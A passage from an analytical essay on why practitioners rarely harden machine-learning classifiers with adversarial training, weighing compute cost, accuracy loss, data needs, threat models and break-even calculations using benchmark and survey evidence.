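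Class imbalance is another difference. Schmidt and colleagues and Dong and colleagues kept the classes balanced in their experiments, whereas fraud may make up 1% of payments or less. At 1%, 50,000 labelled payments would include 500 frauds, and the model has to be robust around these examples, since honest customers don't attack it. Half a million unlabelled payments would add about 5,000 frauds, but if the bank's ordinary classifier missed 30% of them, it would label 1,500 frauds as legitimate. Although these errors would affect only 0.3% of the unlabelled payments, adversarial training would then teach the model to accept all payments close to those 1,500 frauds. The label-noise tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, don't cover this case.

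### Whether data keep teams from hardening

Small or messy datasets mostly reduce what a team gains from adversarial training rather than making it impossible. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, a team gets a robust accuracy of about a third, and with 50,000 it gets about a half if it stops training in time. A standard model gets approximately zero. Whether the gain is worth having depends on the threat. On TinyImageNet, however, adversarial training without outside images produced a model with 51.6% clean accuracy and 21.6% robust accuracy, which few teams would want to use.

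Researchers take the problem seriously. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, called the need for larger datasets a "key hurdle" to using robust models where labelled data are expensive. Practitioners don't seem to bring it up, and it was not among the main obstacles in the interviews by Mink and colleagues or in Pentera's survey. Probably few of the people interviewed had got far enough with hardening to discover that their data were inadequate, so bad data probably didn't discourage most of them from trying.

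Some practitioners who object to robust training may be describing a data problem without knowing it. They often object to the lost accuracy, and part of that loss comes from having too few examples. Carmon and colleagues trained a robust model with 500,000 extra images and got a clean accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for the best earlier model without them. Wang and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of their robust model from about 85% to 91% with a million generated images. A practitioner who tried adversarial training on a small dataset would see accuracy fall sharply and would reasonably blame the method.

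## The view that hardening costs too much for the protection it gives

A team that understands adversarial attacks, takes them seriously, and has the data and tools to defend against them can still decide that hardening isn't worth it. Adversarial training takes more computing and lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the team has to tune and test it. Attackers can still fool the resulting model fairly often, and newer attacks may fool it more often.

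Some of these drawbacks have shrunk considerably since 2018 while others have barely changed, so a practitioner's view of them may be only partly out of date.

### What the attack steps cost

Standard training takes one forward-backward pass through the network per batch to compute the loss and its gradient. Adversarial training first runs an attack with $K$ steps, each of which needs a gradient, and then needs one more gradient to update the weights. That makes $K + 1$ passes, or 11 times the work for the usual $K = 10$. The attack steps must run in sequence because each one starts where the previous one ended.

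The true factor is a little lower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted arithmetic operations instead of passes. Take a forward pass as one unit. The backward pass in standard training costs about two, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals between layers, so a training step costs three. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients and costs only two. The ratio is then

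$$\frac{2K + 3}{3},$$

or about 7.7 for $K = 10$. Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at nine, because their training method also compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

How much a ninefold increase in cost matters depends on the cost of standard training. If standard training costs $20 of rented computing, adversarial training costs $180, and few companies would notice the difference. If standard training costs $20 million, the increase is probably enough to rule out adversarial training.

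### Cheaper training, and how it can collapse

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes about as much computation as standard training. It computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single backward pass, and uses them to take an attack step and update the weights. It repeats this on the same batch, say, eight times, and goes through the training set an eighth as often. The drawback is that the weights change after every attack step, so the model never trains on an attack that has taken several steps against the same weights.

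In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), free training matched ordinary multi-step training on CIFAR-10, with both reaching 44.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On TinyImageNet, free training was 3.5 points behind. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a larger gap on CIFAR-10, with 40.2% for free training and 47.0% for ten-step training. At a budget of 16/255, free training fell to 0%, while ten-step training kept 22.3%.

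The other shortcut is to set $K = 1$, which takes two passes per batch. It often works well for a while and then fails suddenly, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one trip through the training set). Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the same attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

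The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse because it depends on the same one-step attack. Once the network has changed so that a single step no longer points in a harmful direction, the attack does little damage and the loss stays low. Even a three-step attack can miss the problem. Pan found that accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

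Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves. After each epoch, the program measures robust accuracy on held-out images, and if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average. Combined with a modified one-step method, this gave 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 1.05 hours. The best multi-step method in the comparison matched that accuracy, but multi-step training took about two hours. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it, though Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also reports a run without the reset in which robust accuracy collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images.

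So a team can now train a fairly robust small classifier in an afternoon, provided that it tests the result with a strong attack.

### How much accuracy a robust model gives up

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable, because the features that make a model accurate may not be the ones that stay predictive under attack.

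Suppose a fraud classifier has one sturdy feature that is right for 95% of transactions and that a small change can't reverse. It also has 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the correct class and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average points to the correct class about 99.9% of the time, so a standard model relies on them. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.6 can change its mean from 0.3 to −0.3. The weak features of a fraud then look exactly like those of a legitimate payment, and the model is wrong almost every time. A model that uses only the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

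Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the choice. If the sturdy feature is right with probability $p$, and a classifier is wrong on a share $\delta$ of unaltered inputs, Tsipras and colleagues proved that its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't have more than 19% robust accuracy.

The proof assumes that sturdy features can identify at most 95% of cases. If they could identify every case, the conflict would disappear. Photographs seem to contain more sturdy information than current models use, since people still recognise most attacked images. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the conflict comes from the definition of robustness, which requires the same answer throughout a neighbourhood even where the right answer changes. Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous training images also account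 for part of the loss in accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that a loss can be inevitable for some data, but not that the losses practitioners see are inevitable.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists hardened models beside a standard one. The figures below are for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, using AutoAttack or a stronger attack where one exists. The newest entries date from 2024.

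| Data and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | The same network, hardened by Wang and colleagues | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| | Most robust: a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | MixedNUTS, a standard and a hardened network combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
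| | The same network, hardened in 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | Most robust: a Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | MixedNUTS, a standard and a hardened network combined | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The fairest comparison is between two versions of the same network. On CIFAR-10, hardening lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, even with the help of many generated images. That means 234 more mistakes for every 10,000 photographs, whether or not anyone attacks. On ImageNet, the 2020 method lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. The hardened Swin-L scored higher than the standard ResNet-50, but Swin-L is a newer and much larger network that would score higher still with standard training.

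*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares nearly all of 186 hardened models with an ordinarily trained version of the same network, or of a closely related one where no figure existed. The hardened models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points if only exact matches are counted. These averages include many old models, so a team that starts now should do better. Fenaux and colleagues report an average gap of only four points on ImageNet, but they didn't match the networks, so their figure probably understates the loss.

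A company that would otherwise use the best standard model gives up more accuracy by choosing a hardened one. Bunzel reports 91.0% accuracy for that standard model on ImageNet, and every hardened model scores at least nine points lower.

### Whether more computing would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low simply because researchers have trained networks that are too small on too few images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect images, one of these formulas simplifies to

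$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, which counts errors on both clean and attacked images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but nothing removes $E$.

According to the formulas, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their computing budgets. A network with less than a third as many parameters as the previous record holder reached 71.59%, up from 70.69%, with about the same amount of computing. A larger run on 500 million images produced the 73.71% in the table.

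They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then current. This extrapolates far beyond the data, so the exact number means little, but it suggests that scaling alone won't solve the problem. The record model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, which is about a month on a single GPU at the same assumed speed, and longer in practice. That is a lot of computation for a collection of tiny photographs, but a large company can easily afford it.

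Invalid test images account for part of the predicted limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model. The researchers judged 727 invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.5%. If people could classify all the images that the model got right, the average person would score about 90% on the full set, close to the predicted limit. The sample of three colleagues is small, but the result suggests that test scores somewhat understate how well robust models perform.

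Progress on this benchmark has been slow since then. Bunzel (2026) found no model in RobustBench newer than 2024. Pan reduced the cost, but Pan's results, at about 50%, are far below the record, partly because Pan used a small network and no additional images.

### Tuning and testing, again and again

Adversarial training has more settings than standard training, and values that work well on one dataset can work poorly on another. One term in Pan's method works well on CIFAR-10 at a strength of 4.0. On CIFAR-100, that strength gave a robust accuracy of only 11.2%, and lowering it to 1.25 raised robust accuracy to 27.2%. The results are also sensitive to the reset threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch too late and left 7.9%. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a separate study to choose the learning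 rate and batch size before their main experiments, and found that larger datasets needed different values.

Hardened models also take work to test. In the tutorial by Croce and colleagues, a hardened model scores 58% on 50 images under a simple PGD attack, but 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. *RobustBench* reports a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures from the original papers. Croce and colleagues add that adaptive attacks are very time-consuming. These attacks are hard to automate because someone has to study the defence and find its weak point.

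A company has to repeat some of this work whenever it retrains. Suppose a marketplace screens product photographs and retrains its classifier every week, which takes two hours of GPU time. Ten-step adversarial training would take up to 22 hours, adding as many as 1,040 hours a year. At $3 an hour, the extra GPU time would cost up to $3,120. If tuning and testing also take an engineer one additional day each week, those 52 working days would cost many times as much. A good script could automate most of the testing, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when robust accuracy drops by five points just before a release.

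### Whether the protection lasts

Practitioners have good reason to doubt that a defence will last. Many published defences worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, which is much easier than making a model robust.

The earlier linear fraud classifier, which gives a fraudulent transaction a score of 0.6, shows the difference. Suppose the team rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to a feature now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore leaves the transaction unchanged, and a test based on it reports perfect robustness. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when computing the gradient, and lowers every feature by 0.1. Each rounded value also drops by 0.1, the score falls to −0.4, and the fraud still goes through.

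Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reviewed nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, although the developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. An early version of the public RobustBench ranking includes four defences published in 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%, so a company that had put one of them into a product would have paid for almost no protection.

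Adversarial training has held up much better. In the same ranking, the method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0%, close to the 45.8% they measured three years earlier with a weaker attack. The model is trained on strong attacks that use accurate gradients, so its robustness doesn't depend on the attacker failing to find a useful gradient. A better attack usually finds only a few more images that the model misclassifies.

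Small losses of this kind continue. MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained robust model, has a robust accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 according to Bunzel but 73.1% in the table by Croce and colleagues. The lower figure may come from a newer attack, because the table lists the lowest reliable result for each model. A team that uses adversarial training can therefore expect its model's robust accuracy to fall by a few points over the years, but the model probably won't suddenly lose all its protection.

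### Changes that the training did not cover

A more lasting weakness is that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 127 out of 255, about 16 times as much as an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows. Training with that $\ell_\infty$ budget does not prepare the model for such a change, or for a sticker on a road sign, which is even further from the training images.

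Robustness to attacks also doesn't guarantee robustness to bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on photographs with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% correctly, while three hardened models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. They point out that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10. The best $\ell_\infty$ model in their corruption ranking scores 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the standard model. On ImageNet, however, the only $\ell_\infty$ model in the corruption ranking scores slightly below the standard model. A company with outdoor cameras would have to check its own conditions before counting robustness to corruption as a benefit of hardening.

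A team can train against several kinds of attack at once, but this again adds computation. Two attacks of ten steps each, plus the weight update, take 21 passes per batch. The team also has to anticipate the right attacks, and a fraudster can use a different one.

### The price of a guarantee

Certified defences remove the doubt about future attacks, but randomized smoothing requires extra computation each time someone uses the model, because the size of the guarantee depends on how many noisy copies of the input the model classifies.

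In the best case, the model assigns all $n$ noisy copies of an image to the same class. Even then, with a 0.1% chance of error, the method can establish only that the winning class has a probability of at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, this certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and about 1.9 with 100,000. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computing but increases the radius by only about half. Even at 1,000 copies each, a service that classifies a million photographs a day would need a billion passes through the model every day.

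The guarantee is also small compared with the usual attacks on large photographs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who moves each by 4/255 produces a change with an $\ell_2$ length of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 6.1.$$

Cohen and colleagues could certify few ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0, which is still less than half that length. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical because of how much computation they need. Such defences may still suit a system that makes a few important decisions a day, if an $\ell_2$ limit describes what its attackers can do.

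### Which costs have fallen by 2026

The extra computation is now the weakest objection, at least for small image classifiers. Fast methods have roughly halved training time without losing robustness on the standard benchmarks. In Pan's comparison, averaging the weights raised the robust accuracy of multi-step training from 44.3% to 50.5% with almost no extra computation. But for very large models, even doubling the computation is expensive.

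The loss of accuracy from hardening has shrunk, but unevenly. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new hardened models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024 on ImageNet, though much of the ImageNet rise comes from better networks. MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy than the standard CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench table, but it runs two networks for every image. The loss is still serious when there are many classes or no large supply of additional images.

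Tuning and testing still take skilled people, guarantees remain small and slow, and a robust model mainly resists changes that someone anticipated. So P11, who told Mink and colleagues that modellers shouldn't have to adapt, had a reasonable point about accuracy. Whether hardening is worthwhile despite the remaining drawbacks depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

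## The view that most systems do not need hardening

Leaving a model unhardened can also be a sound decision. People who hold this view think that real attackers seldom compute adversarial examples, because easier methods work, and that ordinary controls around a model stop many of the attacks that do arrive. They accept that standard models are easy to fool in a laboratory. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who wrote that many attacks more common than adversarial examples already got past detection, so "why prioritize this one?" *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models.

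The view explains why teams rarely harden their models only if most systems would lose more from hardening than they would gain and teams skip it for roughly that reason. A team that never considered whether hardening was worthwhile may still have been right to skip it, but the view does not explain why it did so.

### Attackers who have no need for small changes

Adversarial training assumes that an attacker is given an ordinary input and can change it only within a small fixed limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who face this restriction. They grouped attackers by which inputs each could submit and looked for a realistic example of each type.

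| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter, and viewers put up with the cropping |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Someone banned from a building walks past guards and a face recognition camera in disguise |
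| Anything that carries certain content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Researchers often justify work on adversarial robustness with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and carmakers have to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, someone who has to get past both a camera and a guard needs a disguise that fools both, so a good mask is more useful than glasses with a pattern computed to fool the camera.

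The researchers also tested attacks that ignore the limit on changes to the image. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened, the best defence of its time against attacks within that limit. Changing only the background pixels, by any amount, defeated the network every time. Another attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

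Some attackers can succeed without altering anything, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Hardening makes this easier. In RobustBench's figures, the standard CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one unaltered photograph in 19, and the hardened version of the same network misclassifies about one in 13.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed in a passage of his own. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily and reliably an attacker can find them, and that a one-step attack finds one almost every time on most undefended models. This is a good objection for fraud detection, because a fraudster wants one particular payment to go through and gains nothing from the model's mistakes on other people's payments.

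### What attackers did to working systems

In the 2023 conference talk on their paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe their search for attackers who compute gradients. They first found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, its detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

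This is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as legitimate and never reached the experts, so the most successful attacks are the most likely to be missing.

The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the team in third place 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. (The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so a low number of queries may have cost a lot of working time.)

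The contest shows that attackers can evade a model without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best. The 108-query attack on the linear fraud classifier doesn't need gradients either. For a team deciding whether to harden its model, whether attackers use gradients matters less than whether their changes fall within a budget the team could train for. Decades-old phishing tricks probably don't, since an attacker who rewrites half a page isn't staying close to any original.

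Attacks that take few resources also have limited effects on some detectors. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested phishing detectors against 12 evasion attacks. The realistic attacks reduced performance by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. The researchers still call these attacks a subtle threat because they take so few resources.

The case against hardening is probably strongest for network intrusion detection, where a model monitors traffic and alerts administrators. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), real attackers can't see such a model's gradients, and these systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. Network features also depend on one another, which rules out many of the changes that a gradient-based attack would compute. The paper concludes that most defences against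 these attacks require a lot of resources in this setting and bring little benefit. According to the paper, attackers would find it much more practical to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

Near the end of their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues return to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### Controls around the model

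A model is usually one part of a larger system, and the other parts can stop an attack without any change to the model's training. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer and gets a delayed result that depends on several of them.

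The delay alone can be a serious obstacle. In the 108-query attack, each of the first seven queries depends on the answer to the one before, so if the bank took a week to respond, they would take seven weeks. The next 100 could go out together and would take one more week, and the last query is the fraudulent payment itself. A bank that retrained its classifier every month would have replaced the model by then, and the attacker's measurements might no longer apply. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models keep changing in this way.

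Other controls are less dependable. Some services store past queries and reject new ones that look too similar, because searching for an adversarial example tends to produce similar queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that these defences cannot be relied on yet, although they had done very well against the leading black-box attacks. A human reviewer helps only if the altered input looks odd to a person, or if the model passes it on for review.

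Another argument is that attackers will target the computers instead of the model. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares machine learning to cryptography, where exploiting a software flaw is much easier than breaking the mathematics. The argument is more convincing for theft of a model or its training data, which are the article's examples, than for evasion, because a fraudster who only has to send an altered payment doesn't need to break into anything.

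### How much access outsiders have

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023. They asked whether outsiders could access the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model. They then compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require, counting two variants of evasion as one kind.

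| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of practitioners whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data, and later to the inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, and usually outputs | 34.6% |
| Model theft | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
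| Inferring general properties of the training data | The model itself | 4.8% |

All six attacks from the academic threat models are possible against some systems. But 25.1% of the practitioners reported no outside access of any kind, and white-box evasion, the attack that adversarial training simulates, was among the attacks least often possible.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume that attackers have too much access. Most of the poisoning papers they compared assume that an attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 10.7% of the practitioners got that share of their data from public sources. Poisoning can also happen indirectly, through third-party models, which nearly half of the practitioners fine-tuned. For black-box evasion, eight of 11 attacks in the literature needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but 36.5% of the practitioners allowed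 no queries and 15.5% allowed fewer than 100.

The mismatch on queries is smaller than it looks, however, because a system that accepts 5,000 queries is also open to an attack that needs 500. About 24% of the practitioners allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, so judging by query limits alone, ten of the 11 attacks would be feasible against roughly a quarter of these systems.

The survey may also understate access to models because it groups clients with employees rather than with outsiders. A model that only clients can query could therefore count as closed. P08, the banking data scientist whom Mink and colleagues interviewed, had a system that clients could query directly. The survey answers are also self-reported, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher.

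### A break-even calculation

Raff and colleagues turn the choice into a comparison of expected costs. Suppose a standard model has accuracy $A$, hardening lowers it by $z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the standard model succeeds, while the hardened model is wrong on attacks only as often as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same and training is free, hardening pays when

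$$z < pA.$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, a hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues use this calculation to advise most companies against hardening. (They add that hardening helps most when the standard model is least accurate, but their formula implies the reverse, because $pA$ grows with $A$.)

The assumption about the hardened model is too kind, since robust accuracy is well below clean accuracy in practice. With the RobustBench figures for the standard and hardened versions of the same CIFAR-10 network, hardening costs 2.34 points on ordinary inputs and gains 67.31 points on attacked ones. It breaks even when attacks make up

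$$p = \frac{2.34}{2.34 + 67.31} \approx 3.4\%$$

of inputs. For the ImageNet network hardened in 2020, the result is about 26%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce another comparison, in which attackers had to be present at least 7.1% of the time to justify one hardened model, and a second hardened model was never the best choice. Few companies face attacks on that scale, although a spam filter might.

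Errors rarely cost the same, though, and this changes the answer more than anything else. Take an invented payment company that makes one million decisions a month. Hardening costs it two points of clean accuracy, or 20,000 extra errors, and at €1 each these cost €20,000. A successful attack costs €500, and hardening cuts the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 40%. Each attempt then costs the company €200 less on average, so hardening pays if there are more than

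$$\frac{20{,}000}{(0.8 - 0.4) \times 500} = 100$$

attempts a month. That is 0.01% of all decisions. If a successful attack cost only €1, like an ordinary error, the company would need 50,000 attempts, or 5% of all decisions. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | Saving per attempt | Attempts a month needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | €200 | 100 |
| A successful attack costs €5,000 | €2,000 | 10 |
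| A successful attack costs €50 | €20 | 1,000 |
| Hardening costs 0.2 points of clean accuracy | €200 | 10 |
| Attackers adapt, so hardening cuts their success only to 70% | €50 | 400 |
| Another control stops 90% of attempts before they reach the model | €20 | 1,000 |

The last row shows how other controls weaken the case for hardening. The company would still lose €20,000 a month to ordinary errors, but the hardened model would have far fewer attacks left to stop.

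Computing and staff add to the cost. If they came to €10,000 a month, the company would need 150 attempts instead of 100. Raff and colleagues expect a larger effect because they estimate that hardening takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted only a roughly ninefold increase, so training costs probably matter less than Raff and colleagues suggest.

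Raff and colleagues accept that unequal costs can reverse their advice. Their example is a loan that a lender approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can compel repayment. A criminal may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. The costs of these two mistakes can differ by orders of magnitude, so hardening may be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

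### Attacks on record and attacks that nobody counts

Real attacks on machine learning do happen. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of them described what the researchers recognised as an attack on machine learning, three involving evasion and two involving poisoning. Of the other replies, nine were empty or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

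Even the five cases are not all clear. One evasion case involved job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances. The other two evasion cases were image recognition errors by autonomous vehicles, and the practitioners themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them, and adversarial training would not have helped against this.

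Another practitioner mentioned something like a poisoning attack on a malware detector. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. This was an accident caused by a badly configured filter.

Outside the survey, *PortSwigger's The behavior of machine learning systems can be manipulated* reports that demonstrators have used stickers and makeup against surveillance cameras with face recognition, and describes this as the first real use of adversarial attacks on such systems. Makeup, like the wigs in the fake driving licence case, can change a face far more than a small limit per pixel would allow. Most of the known cases therefore support the claim that attackers use simple means, but not the stronger claim that nobody attacks models.

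The true number of attacks is probably higher, but it's hard to say by how much. None of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a model for attacks. A bank would eventually notice that it had lost money to fraud, but it would have little reason to ask whether the fraudster had computed the payment details to fool the model or the model had made an ordinary mistake. One of the 139 practitioners had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, and share the results to help others get past them. The researchers didn't count this among the five attacks because it came up in an answer to another question.

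An empty incident database is weak evidence that attacks are rare. It is somewhat better evidence that attacks seldom cause spectacular failures, because journalists would probably report those.

### Whether teams have made this calculation

If teams chose their defences by weighing risks, those with more reason to worry should have more protection. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues found this pattern: practitioners who had experienced a circumvention reported more protective measures (p = 0.012), as did those who expected to become a target (p = 0.013). Organisations with more machine learning experience also had more measures, but organisation size made no detectable difference.

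The same pattern would appear if companies acted only after they had suffered harm. The survey covered attacks and controls at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. The link between controls and expected attacks fits planning ahead better, though past attacks may be why people expect more. Protective measures may also lead companies to discover circumventions, since a team with an incident response plan is more likely to notice one.

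The finding is weak evidence about hardening. The survey counted measures such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, and a company could have several of these and still use only standard training. Many of the reported circumventions also weren't attacks on models.

When practitioners explained why evasion wasn't relevant to them, their most common reasons were that an attacker couldn't reach the inputs (11 replies), that the attack made no sense for their use of the model (10) and that nobody would have a motive (7). These are the right things to consider. But five replies discussed training data, which has nothing to do with evasion, and P15's case, discussed earlier, shows that a practitioner can easily be wrong about who can reach a model.

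There is less evidence that companies deliberately choose how much access to allow. In the 2024 survey, practitioners who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders detectably less access to their models or data. The researchers tested many relationships at once and set a strict threshold for statistical significance, so they could have missed a weak connection. Business needs may also determine access, because a company that sells predictions has to let customers submit inputs.

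Hardly any team can have made the full calculation. A team would have to monitor its model to count attempted attacks, attack the model itself to estimate the attackers' chance of success, and have a hardened version to measure the loss of accuracy. Published research contains little information about costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in money, and none of the papers counted the attacker's or defender's working time.

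Many teams don't need exact figures on how often their models are attacked. P11 made macroeconomic forecasts for government finance, and it's hard to imagine even ten people a month trying to fool such a model. A rough judgement is enough in that case and is probably correct. Fraud detection, spam filtering and malware detection need better estimates, because attackers certainly exist and changing a single assumption can move the break-even point from 10 attempts a month to 1,000. A payment company that doesn't know whether it faces 50 or 500 evasion attempts a month can't tell whether hardening would save it money.

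## Where hardened models are in use, and which explanations those cases support

A few organisations run hardened models that many people use. These cases help us choose between the explanations because we would expect different adopters under each one. If the only obstacle were a lack of knowledge, teams that know about adversarial examples would build robust models from the start. If it were a lack of tools, hardening would spread wherever suitable code was available. If most systems don't need hardening, it should appear mainly where attackers are active and can do real damage. If hardening is too expensive or reduces accuracy too much, the adopters should be rich or have found a method that sacrifices little accuracy.

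Two cases have good documentation: Gmail's malware detection, and language models whose developers train them to resist prompt injection.

### Gmail's file-type classifier

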